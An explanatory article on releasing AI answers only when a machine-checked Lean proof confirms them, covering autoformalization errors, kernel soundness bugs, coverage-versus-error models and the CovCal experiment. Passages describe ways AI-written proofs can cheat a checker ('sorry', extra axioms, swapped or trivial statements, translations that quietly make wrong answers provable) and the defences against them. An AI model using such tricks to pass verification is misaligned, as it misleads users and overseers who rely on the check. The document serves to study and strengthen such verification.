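# Releasing only formally verified AI answers, and the trade-off between coverage and refusals

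## What it means to release only verified answers

A verified-answer filter is a program that releases an AI model's answer to its user only if a machine has checked a mathematical proof that the answer is correct. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal. The filter is meant to block wrong answers, which language models can write so fluently that they read much like right ones.

Such a filter needs the question in a form that a machine can reason about. This form is a formal specification, which states, in a language with exact rules, what a correct answer or program must satisfy. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, people or AI models write statements and proofs, and the software checks every step. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is more automatic but more limited. It takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and checks whether any solution satisfies all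 of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*, give the example of planning a meeting. Each of three people has two possible days: Monday and Tuesday for David, Tuesday and Wednesday for Emma, and Tuesday and Thursday for Alex. A language model turns the request into constraints, and the solver finds that Tuesday satisfies them.

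### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks, "What is the sum of the first n odd numbers?", and the model answers "n squared". The answer is right for small cases (1 + 3 is 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 is 9), but checking such cases can't prove it for every n.

The filter first has to turn the question and the answer together into one claim that Lean can read. When an AI model does this translation from ordinary language, the step goes by the name of autoformalization. For the odd numbers, one line is enough:

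```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

The part in the first brackets makes this a claim about every natural number n. The ∑ adds up the terms 2i + 1 as i runs through `Finset.range n`, the numbers from 0 to n − 1. This convention puzzled at least one newcomer in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), the record of Lean's user forum. For n = 4, the statement is that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the original question or claim, as this one does.

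So far there is only a statement, and Lean accepts false statements as well as true ones. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows this with an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the numbers to be zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. Lean compiles this statement but will never compile a proof of it.

The next stage is to search for a proof. An AI model writes a candidate, Lean checks it, and the error messages from a failed attempt can guide the next one. The search is short for the claim that the first n odd numbers sum to n². *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals* (2026), the output of an automated pipeline from ordinary language to Lean, uses the standard proof by induction. For n = 0 the sum is empty and both sides are 0. If the claim holds for some n, then adding the next odd number,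 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The Lean proof takes a handful of lines because commands called tactics fill in the routine algebra. Nipkow's Isabelle proof in *Summing natural numbers* takes one line.

Each tactic produces a piece of a proof term, which is a fully explicit derivation. Lean passes that term to its kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic. If it accepts the term, the filter releases "n squared". If it rejects the term, the search continues, and the user gets a refusal if time runs out before a proof passes.

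A careful filter also has to guard against two kinds of cheating. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, or assume a convenient new axiom, so the filter must check which axioms the finished proof depends on. It must also check that the model has not replaced the statement with an easier one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For both, it recommends a tool called comparator, which keeps a trusted copy of the statement, builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the trusted copy.

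### Why nobody has to trust the model

Finding a proof can take any amount of ingenuity and luck. Checking one means walking once through a finite list of steps, each of which either follows a rule or doesn't. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years to write, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*; Hales led that project. By contrast, one of Lean's newer checkers gets through the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems. (The 100 seconds are for proofs that Lean has already exported in explicit form.)

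As long as the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false formal statement, the author of a proof can be careless, biased or hostile without doing damage. Bugs in the tactics, which are large and complicated programs, do no damage either, because the kernel rejects any bad proof term they produce. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it without having to trust the first.

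The idea is older than language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source, and a year later Necula worked out the details in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The party that receives the code publishes a safety policy, such as rules about which memory addresses a program may read. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver computes from the program a logical formula that, if true, guarantees compliance, and then checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. The receiver has to trust its own policy and a simple checking algorithm, but it doesn't need to know anything about the producer. Most changes to the code or the proof make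 the check fail, and if an altered package still passes, its code still obeys the policy.

An answer filter divides the labour in the same way, except in how the specification is written. Necula's receiver writes one safety policy by hand and applies it to every program that arrives. An answer filter needs a new specification for each question, and an AI model usually writes it. The filter can therefore still depend on a model to write the right specification, even though it doesn't need to trust the model that writes the proofs.

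Kernels are programs and can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a serious bug in its kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the proof, because a week-old version contained a different bug. Such checkers work from stored proof terms, which Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, called a dead weight on memory. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

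Two days later, de Moura reported more bugs in the kernel, found with the help of an OpenAI system, and nanoda caught all of them. Since October, Lean has also shipped with a checker that has a machine-checked proof of consistency. The proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but not in the compiler underneath. Breitner (2026), who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without a human asking it to. If a filter runs two up-to-date checkers, a false proof seems very unlikely to get through, and errors seem more likely to occur earlier in the pipeline.

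### Where a query drops out

A query can fail to produce a good answer in five ways: the system may produce no formal statement, an ill-formed one, or an unfaithful one; the search may find no proof within the time limit; or the answer may be false. Each refusal lowers the system's coverage, the share of all queries for which it releases an answer.

Many questions have no formal counterpart, and others have one that the available library cannot yet express. Xena looked at a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The statement alone, without any proof, relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacked some of the necessary definitions.

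Ill-formed statements are the easiest failure to fix. In the odd-numbers theorem, writing the word `in` instead of the sign ∈ is enough to cause one. Older versions of Mathlib accepted `in`, but the current notation does not, and *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns the model about this mistake in its instructions. Lean reports such errors immediately, so the translator can try again.

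With an unfaithful statement Lean has nothing to object to. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, corrected one in miniF2F, a much-used collection of 488 competition and school problems in Lean, and it happens to be the odd-numbers theorem. The brackets were in the wrong place, so that the formula added 1 once, at the end, instead of adding it to every term:

```
(∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, 2 * i) + 1 = n ^ 2
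```

The left side comes to n² − n + 1, which equals n² only when n is 1. The statement is therefore false and has no proof, so a filter that relied on it would refuse a correct answer. Now suppose the model had answered n² − n + 1 instead. That is wrong, since for n = 2 it gives 3 and the true sum is 4. But with the same misplaced brackets, the formal statement would be true and easy to prove. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the filter would release a wrong answer with a valid proof attached. The same translation error can therefore make the filter refuse a correct answer or release a wrong one, depending on what the model answered.

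Slips of this sort often come from conventions that differ between Lean and ordinary mathematics. Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, and *TheoremForge* (2026) lists overlooking this among the typical errors of AI translators. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of the formula t² − 12t + 180, which should equal 160 at t = 2. With natural numbers, 4 − 24 becomes 0 and the result is 180, which makes a true claim false. Using an SMT solver does not prevent translation errors either. In the meeting example of Zhang and colleagues, the model's first set of constraints recorded the days on which each person might be free but left out that they were busy on the others, so the solver could have picked a day when somebody was not available.

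Errors in a formal statement can come from the original wording as well as from the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes translation errors from cases where the original wording leaves out details and cases where the original is not what its author meant. Even "the first n odd numbers" is slightly imprecise, because −1 is also odd and someone has to decide that the count starts at 1.

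Lean cannot determine whether a formal statement is the intended one, as *The Lean Language Reference* points out. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), notes that compiling is no evidence of this either. Someone has to read the statement, or it has to be tested. Setting n = 2, for example, immediately exposes the misplaced brackets. Zhang and colleagues propose generating such tests automatically and having several models criticise one another's translations, which should catch many errors but does not prove that a translation is correct.

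Even a faithful, true statement can go unproved if the search ends too soon. Ren and colleagues' prover solved 82.4% of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192. A filter limited to 32 attempts would have rejected about 16 theorems that a longer search could prove. Provers have improved a great deal since early 2025, but any search still needs a limit on time or attempts.

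Finally, the answer may be false. If the model replies "n² + n", the faithful statement fails at n = 1, so no search will find a proof that a sound kernel accepts, and the filter correctly refuses. But a hard proof or a botched translation can lead to the same refusal, so a missing proof does not show that an answer is false. A system can learn more by also searching for a proof of the negation, which it would find quickly in this case. That proof refutes only the formal statement, however. If the translation put the brackets in the wrong place, the system could just as rigorously refute a mistranslation of the correct answer, "n squared".

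### Two other uses of formal verification

People also use the phrase "formally verified AI" for work that aims to prove a theorem about a neural network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, for instance that no sufficiently small change to a picture can alter the label a classifier gives it. Zhang and colleagues list rigorous analysis of a model's behaviour separately from attaching a solver to it. Proving such a theorem requires analysing the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. An answer filter doesn't use the weights, so it works the same way with any model, including one whose weights are secret, but it establishes nothing about an answer until that answer has its own proof.

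Checkers are also used in training. Ren and colleagues had their model write 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems per round, and gave a reward of 1 to each proof that Lean verified and 0 to the rest. This training makes correct proofs more frequent but does not guarantee that any particular proof is correct. A filter can use the trained model to search for proofs, and a better prover reduces refusals, but the kernel must still check each proof before release.

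## How coverage, refusals and errors depend on one another

Coverage and refusals always add up to 100%, so a system that answers 70% of its queries refuses 30%. A verified-answer filter therefore doesn't literally trade coverage against refusals, although people often describe it that way.

The phrase "trade-off between coverage and refusals" usually refers to one of two real trade-offs. The first is between coverage and released error, the share of released answers that are wrong. A laxer filter lets more answers through, and some of the extra ones are wrong. The second is between breadth, the range of questions a system accepts at all, and the refusal rate. Suppose a system for a narrow field answers 70 of 100 queries. Its owner then opens it to 100 harder queries from neighbouring fields, and it answers 10 of those. It now answers 80 queries instead of 70 and nobody is worse off, but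 its refusal rate has doubled from 30% to 60%.

Published figures depend on breadth in the same way. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a Lean filter on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They set aside 122 problems that didn't suit automatic marking, such as those needing a diagram, and found proofs for 105 of the other 378. That is 28% of the problems kept, or 21% of the original set.

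### A small model of the filter

Five numbers give a rough model of how coverage and released error arise:

- f is the share of queries for which the system produces a well-formed formal statement.
- g is the share of those statements that are faithful.
- a is the chance that the AI model's answer is right.
- p is the chance that the search finds a proof in time when the statement is faithful and the answer is right.
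- u is the chance that the search finds a proof of an unfaithful statement.

The last number averages over very different mistakes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates them with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (among the real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. One Lean translation omits the condition that the set is nonempty. (The English sentence omits it too, but mathematicians take it for granted.) A function on an empty set has no maximum, so this version is false and no proof search can succeed. Another translation has "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. It means only that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, so any prover will prove it at once.

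An answer can get through the filter in two ways. Either the statement is faithful, the answer is right and the search succeeds, or the statement is unfaithful and the search succeeds anyway. A sound checker stops every wrong answer whose statement is faithful. Adding up the two routes gives

```
coverage = f × [ g×a×p + (1 − g)×u ]
```

Every wrong answer that gets out must have taken the unfaithful route, so

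```
released error ≤ (1 − g)×u / [ g×a×p + (1 − g)×u ]
```

The second formula does not contain the share f, so formalizing more queries raises coverage without affecting released error, as long as the additional translations are as good as the existing ones.

Take f = 0.8, g = 0.9, a = 0.9, p = 0.7 and u = 0.3. Out of 1,000 queries:

| Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|
| Released: faithful statement, right answer, proof found | 454 |
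| Released: unfaithful statement, proof found | 24 |
| Refused: no well-formed statement | 200 |
| Refused: faithful statement and right answer, but no proof in time | 194 |
| Refused: faithful statement of a wrong answer | 72 |
| Refused: unfaithful statement, no proof found | 56 |

The filter releases 478 answers and refuses 522, so coverage is 48%. At most 24 of the released answers (5.0%) are wrong. Of the refusals, 256 are due to translation, 194 are due to the limits of proof search, and only 72 are the kind the filter is meant to make. If 90% of the model's answers are right in each table row where their correctness isn't given, about 425 of the 522 refused answers (81%) were right.

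The 5.0% is an upper limit because an answer can be right even when its proof is irrelevant. The true figure can be much lower. Bourigault and colleagues audited 45 of their formal statements by hand and estimated that only about 43% of the proved ones were faithful, which would allow for a released error of up to 57%. When they released every answer that had a proof, the actual released error was 12%. For one problem whose answer was 129, the formal statement claimed only that some number is both greater than 125 and equal to 129. The answer was right, but the proof did not support it, because the same statement with 130 in place of 129 would have been just as easy to prove.

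### More search and stricter translation

If the prover runs for longer, so that p rises to 0.9 and u to 0.5, coverage rises from 48% to 62% and the limit on released error rises from 5.0% to 6.4%. Both rise because a longer search proves more of the statements it is given, including the unfaithful ones.

The number of wrong answers released can only grow with more search. Their share of all released answers grows only if u rises by a larger factor than p, as it does here. The share can also fall. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) identified 81 problems in the miniF2F collection whose Lean statements were much easier than the originals, and wrote faithful versions. An older prover solved 47 of the easy versions and only 17 of the faithful ones, while a stronger prover solved 73 and 55 respectively. For mistranslations of this sort, u is higher than p, but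 the ratio between them shrinks as the prover improves, because even a weak prover can prove most of the easy statements.

Repeated attempts at the whole task need more care than a longer search for one proof. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that makes N independent attempts at a question and submits one of those that a verifier accepts, chosen at random. Let s be the chance that an attempt is accepted, and c the chance that it is both accepted and right. The chance of submitting a right answer is then

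```
(c / s) × [ 1 − (1 − s)^N ]
```

The term in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction c/s is the precision of what the verifier accepts, and more attempts do not improve it. With s = 20% and c = 19%, the chance of success is 19% with one attempt and 85% with ten, and it approaches 95% as N grows. Across a mixture of questions, precision can fall as the number of attempts grows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this for AI-written programs that had to pass a set of tests. The tasks that needed many attempts tended to be the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

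Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as verifiers that make no such mistakes. That is fair if people have fixed the formal statement in advance. If each attempt includes a new translation, however, the pipeline can accept wrong answers, and repetition makes this much more likely. In the example above, a single translation of a wrong answer has a 10% chance of being unfaithful and then a 30% chance of being proved, so the wrong answer passes 3% of the time. If the tries are independent, a system that keeps translating the same wrong answer until something passes has a 46% chance of accepting it within 20 tries. Settling on a translation before the proof search starts is safer.

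Checking translations more strictly has the opposite effect from searching longer. Suppose the filter translates each query twice and drops it if the two versions disagree, and that this test keeps 95% of faithful statements but only 20% of unfaithful ones. With the original values of p and u, coverage falls from 48% to 44%, while the limit on released error falls from 5.0% to 1.1%. The loss of coverage is small compared with the reduction in the error limit, but this depends on the two translations not sharing the same mistakes.

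### Where the model is too simple

The formulas apply one average rate to every query and treat the rates as unrelated. If both assumptions held, only 8 of the 80 unfaithful statements in the example would go with wrong answers, so released error could not exceed 1.7%. It could approach the upper limit of 5.0% only if wrong answers and unfaithful translations occurred together. They probably do to some extent, since a question that is hard for the model that answers it may well be hard for the one that translates it.

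A more direct link arises when a translator turns a wrong answer into a provable statement. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions to make each one wrong, and gave both versions to eight AI translators. Faithful translations of the altered steps should be false, but many of the translations could be proved because the translator had silently repaired the error or changed the problem around it. In one case, the translator declared x to be a whole number in a problem that required 3 to the power x to equal 5. No whole number satisfies that, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. Among four translators built specially for the job, those that did best on correct steps were also the most prone to this. Four general-purpose models did it far less. The likely cause is training that rewards provable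 statements. A filter built on such a translator has a higher u when the answer is wrong.

The faithful share g is hard to measure. Ospanov and colleagues had an AI judge and human Lean experts assess the same translator on problems in their original competition wording. The judge passed 98.4% of the translations, while the experts passed only 75.4%. Lowering g from 0.9 to 0.75 in the example raises the limit on released error from 5.0% to 13.7%, so relying on an overly lenient judge can lead to underestimating the risk by more than half.

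The same paper reports results for a full pipeline, in which experts screened the translations before the prover ran on them. The pipeline proved statements for 65.6% of the competition-style test problems, and for 61.5% of the problems the proof also counted as a solution to the original. So even after human screening, about 6% of the proofs were of something much easier than the question.

Finally, the model assumes that the checker is sound. The kernel bugs of July 2026 show that this assumption can fail, but such a failure would affect these numbers far less than a change of a few points in g.

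### Comparison with a confidence threshold

Chow, in work that culminated in a 1970 paper, studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, which is now called the reject option. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a system by its coverage and its risk. When answers are simply right or wrong, risk is the same as released error. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The curve runs from the error rate when the system answers everything to the largest coverage it can reach with no errors, which can be zero.

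Most systems control the trade-off between coverage and error with a confidence threshold, releasing only answers that score high enough. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested eleven language models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models had to list the facts needed for each question, rate their confidence in each fact, and answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced average coverage from 94.5% to 87.6% and the error rate among released answers from 11.5% to 10.3%. Compared with answering everything, the strictest setting refused 12.3% of the questions and avoided wrong answers on 4.2%, so about two in three refusals withheld an answer that would have been right.

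Şenol mainly reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which fell from 10.9% to 8.9% over the same range. This measure looks better partly because refused questions stay in the denominator, so a system that refused everything would score zero. In the 1,000-query example, the 24 possible errors are 5.0% of the answers but 2.4% of the queries. Amazon's per-request soundness, discussed later, also includes refusals in the denominator.

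Lowering a confidence threshold far enough lets a system answer every question, but a proof filter can't release an answer to a question it can't formalize, whatever its settings. A threshold also works for any subject. However, a confidence score is only as reliable as its record on similar questions, and it tends to fail when a model is consistently wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that systematic errors can escape checks for agreement between several answers. Asking other models to judge the answers is of limited help. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. By contrast, a kernel rejects an invalid proof regardless of how many models accept it.

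Replacing the kernel with an AI verifier gives something in between. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend its answer while another questioned it, and released the answer only if the second model accepted it without revision. On hard science questions, one pair of models answered 77% of the questions and got 84% of those right, while another pair answered 43% and got 98% of those right. On a harder exam that was too difficult for the verifiers, some weak pairs' accepted answers were no more accurate than their rejected ones, or were less accurate. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, found similarly uneven results when small models checked their own answers. One 7-billion-parameter model became far better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on a science test, while another model's self-checks on questions about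 misconceptions were no better than chance.

In practice, a proof filter can do worse than a confidence threshold. In Bourigault and colleagues' MATH-500 experiment, a confidence threshold answered 89% of the problems and got 97% of those right. Releasing an answer whenever it had a proof covered about a fifth of the problems, with 88% right. The same model got 91% right by giving its most frequent answer to every problem. The system tried to formalize up to four candidate answers per problem, so a wrong candidate with an irrelevant proof could be released instead of a right one with no proof. The models were small, and the result reflects the quality of their translations more than proof checking itself. Still, it shows that a filter with a poor translator can make answers less reliable while also refusing most problems.

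### Refusals that no search can remove

Even with perfect translations and unlimited time, a filter would have to refuse some questions. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has machine-checkable proofs contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. The best-known example from ordinary mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which the usual axioms of set theory do not settle.

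This means that some of a filter's searches never end. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually reach a proof of the statement or of its negation if one exists. If neither proof exists, the program will run forever, and no general method can identify all such statements in advance. Some timeouts are therefore inevitable, as Cornish and colleagues note.

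Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the counterpart for software. It says that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers what a program does, not how its code is written. The same limit applies to crashes. Adding a crashing instruction to the end of a program that cannot otherwise crash produces a program that crashes exactly when the original finishes, and Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program finishes.

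In any given sound proof system, some programs that never crash cannot be proved crash-free. If they all could be, an algorithm could run any program while searching for a proof that it never crashes. Eventually the program would crash or the search would find a proof, so the algorithm could decide whether any given program crashes, which is known to be impossible.

These theorems rule out a method that works for every statement or every program, but a filter only needs proofs for the answers it releases, so they are less damaging than they sound. People mostly ask questions that ordinary reasoning can settle, and programmers usually have a reason for thinking that their code works, which can be written out as a proof. If the reason is too obscure, they can often change the program, for example by adding an explicit check before a risky operation. The theorems don't apply to some restricted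 kinds of problem. The meeting-planning constraints in the previous section, for instance, have only finitely many possible solutions, so a solver can always finish in principle.

The 488 problems of miniF2F suggest that the theoretical limits rarely matter. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 formal statements that had no proof, all because of translation errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Their corrected collection includes a Lean proof for every problem. Competition problems are a favourable sample, since they are chosen for having solutions. Still, when a filter times out, the cause is much more likely to be a mistranslation, a wrong answer or a long proof than a theoretical limit on what can be proved. Time limits are a serious constraint and cause all 194 search failures in the 1,000-query example, but faster provers and bigger computing budgets can ease them.

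### Choosing an operating point

How strict a filter should be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. For a single query, Chow's rule is to answer if the expected harm from answering is less than the harm from refusing. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the same rule in the instructions of exams for AI models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and at 90% confidence the expected gain of 0.9 equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 9.

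The rule can also be used to compare whole systems. The table below uses this section's example, where the short search has p = 0.7 and u = 0.3, the long search has p = 0.9 and u = 0.5, and the translation check keeps 95% of faithful statements and 20% of unfaithful ones. Losses are per 100 queries, with one refusal as the unit. They are calculated for the filter's worst case, in which every proof of an unfaithful statement releases a wrong answer, but they leave out the cost of computing.

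| System | Answered | Wrong | Cost if an error = 3 refusals | = 10 | = 50 | = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 10 | **30** | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Short search | 48 | 2.4 | 59 | 76 | 172 | 292 |
| Long search | 62 | 4.0 | 50 | 78 | 238 | 438 |
| Short search with translation check | 44 | 0.5 | 58 | 61 | **80** | 104 |
| Long search with translation check | 56 | 0.8 | 46 | **52** | 84 | 124 |
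| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

If an error is less than about five times as bad as a refusal, the filter isn't worth using, because it withholds too many right answers. Above that point, the long search with a translation check is the best choice, until errors are about 40 times as bad and the shorter search with the same check does better. Above roughly 90 times, even the strictest version makes too many mistakes, and the system should not answer at all. The translation check matters more than the length of the search. Adding it to either search lowers the total penalty for errors and refusals at every weighting in the table.

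Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with programs and tests. Even when they ignored the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer once a faulty program carried a penalty. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a correct one.

When the system can't prove an answer, it can still show it to the user, labeled as unverified. In the example, about 19% of the refused answers are wrong, so by Chow's rule showing them is worthwhile if an error is less than about five times as bad as a refusal. A clear label may also make each error less harmful, since the user knows to check.

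Operators often can't say how many refusals would be as bad as one error. They can instead set a maximum error rate among released answers and seek the highest coverage within it, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the operator estimates the expected loss for each query and refuses those above a cut-off. A proof filter is hard to tune this way because a proof either exists or doesn't, so every proved answer looks equally safe. To rank the proved answers, the operator needs an estimate of how likely each translation is to be faithful.

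## Lean as a filter on school mathematics problems

Proved answers can be ranked by how often the model gives them. If 30 of 32 attempts at a problem end in the same answer, that answer is probably right. If Lean has a proof only for an answer that came up once, a bad translation is more likely than a correct answer. Bourigault and colleagues built a filter called CovCal on this idea and tested it on their 378 problems from MATH-500. It did worse than a simple confidence threshold. Their experiment also shows how much data it takes to guarantee a low error rate.

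### Earlier systems

Three earlier systems also checked a model's mathematics with a proof assistant, but they used the proofs to choose between answers and never refused to answer.

Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust*, sampled 64 solutions per problem and had a language model translate each one into Isabelle ten times. They took the most frequent answer among solutions with a verified proof, or the most frequent answer overall if no solution had one. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, plain voting got 67.2% right. Voting among verified solutions got 71.4% when the model that wrote the solutions also translated them, and 79.4% when GPT-3.5 did the translation, so changing the translator raised accuracy more than adding verification did.

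Zhou and colleagues also noticed that many translations had contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 together with x < 0, which make any conclusion provable. To catch these, they replaced the conclusion with "False" and ran the prover again. If the prover still succeeded, they threw the statement away.

*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) used Lean instead of Isabelle and reported smaller gains. On MATH-500, the gain was 1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On 40 harder competition problems, the headline improvement of 8.33% was an increase from 12 right answers to 13.

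Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, checked the individual steps of a solution. Each step received one of four verdicts:

- It needs no checking, for instance because it only repeats something.
- The translation into Lean failed.
- The translation succeeded and the prover found a proof.
- The translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

A very small neural network turned the sequence of verdicts into a score, and the system combined this with an AI grader's score to choose one of five solutions. With Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, it chose a correct answer for 60.0% of the problems, compared with 50.5% for voting and 58.1% for the best grader alone. At least one of the five solutions was correct for 70.8% of the problems, so no method of choosing could have done better.

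The verdict on a single step only weakly predicted whether the solution's final answer was right. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a correct step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere.

### How CovCal works

Qwen2.5-Math, a small mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, writes 32 solutions to each problem. CovCal groups equivalent final answers, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, into answer classes and weights each class by its share of the 32 solutions. For each of the four heaviest classes, a general coding model of the same size writes four Lean statements of the problem with that class's answer filled in. The coding model can try once to repair each statement that doesn't compile. Lean then runs a fixed list of standard tactics on the statements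 that compile, for at most 20 seconds per attempt.

CovCal computes three measures for each problem:

- **Typed coverage** is the share of the 32 solutions whose answer class has at least one Lean statement that compiles.
- **Proved coverage** is the share of the 32 solutions whose answer class has a proof.
- **Formal margin** is the weight of the heaviest proved class minus the weight of the heaviest class without a proof.

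Typed and proved coverage are shares of the votes on one problem, while the filter's coverage is still the share of all problems that it answers.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 1/2, 8 give 3/4 and 4 give 2/3. Lean has a proof for 1/2. The statement for 2/3 compiles but remains unproved, and no statement compiles for 3/4. Typed coverage is then 24/32, or 75%, and proved coverage is 20/32, or 62.5%. The most common unproved answer is 3/4, so the formal margin is 20/32 − 8/32, or 37.5%.

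CovCal releases the proved answer with the most weight if all three measures reach their thresholds, and otherwise refuses. It also refuses if Lean verifies proofs of two different answers to the same problem, because this usually means that a translation is wrong.

CovCal needs these thresholds because it cannot directly check whether a translation is faithful. If every translation were faithful, a proof would settle the question, however many votes a rival answer had.

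### When the proved answer was right

Lean proved at least one answer for 105 of the 378 problems (28%). When a problem had several proved answers, the table counts the one with the most weight.

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Proved answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 283 | about 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

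Bourigault and colleagues call this pattern a coverage cliff. The 20% figure at the bottom of the cliff is imprecise because it represents two right answers out of about ten problems. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Still, a large drop makes sense. When proved coverage is below 25%, Lean has usually proved an uncommon answer and not the model's most common one. The most common answer is right for 91% of the problems overall, so the uncommon answer is usually wrong.

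One problem asks for the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y. Of the 32 solutions, 28 gave the right answer, 16√3, but their Lean statements didn't compile. One solution gave 16, which the translator turned into "16 = 16", and Lean proved it. A filter that released every proved answer would have released 16. CovCal refused because the formal margin was 1/32 − 28/32, or −84%.

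Most of the losses occurred before any proof search began. The 378 problems produced 1,403 answer classes. The translator wrote nothing usable for 741 of these and wrote statements that didn't compile for another 251. A further 271 had a statement that the tactics failed to prove, although no search ran out of time. The remaining 140 had a proof.

Only one answer per problem can be right, so at most 378 of the classes should have been proved. But a good translator should produce well-formed statements for wrong answers too, and this one failed to do so for 71% of all classes. On a problem asking for the product of four cosines, the model gave the right answer, 1/16, in 27 of 32 solutions, but the filter had to refuse because no statement compiled for that answer or any other.

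Average proved coverage fell from 44% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels to 16% on the hardest, and the share of proved answers that were right fell from 100% to 74%.

### What the proofs established

Lean accepted 314 proofs across the 105 problems. An automatic check classified 40% of the proved statements as true calculations and 33% as other true statements, such as claims that a number with some property exists. Another 23% were identities of the form X = X. The translator's instructions forbade such identities and required a theorem that would be false if the answer were wrong.

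The 43% estimate of faithfulness comes from one annotator's reading of 45 examples drawn from the different groups, with the results weighted by group size. All six calculations were faithful, but none of the identities or the six other true statements were. The estimate is rough because the two largest groups had only six examples each, but it is far below the 74% of statements that the automatic check classed as both true and non-trivial.

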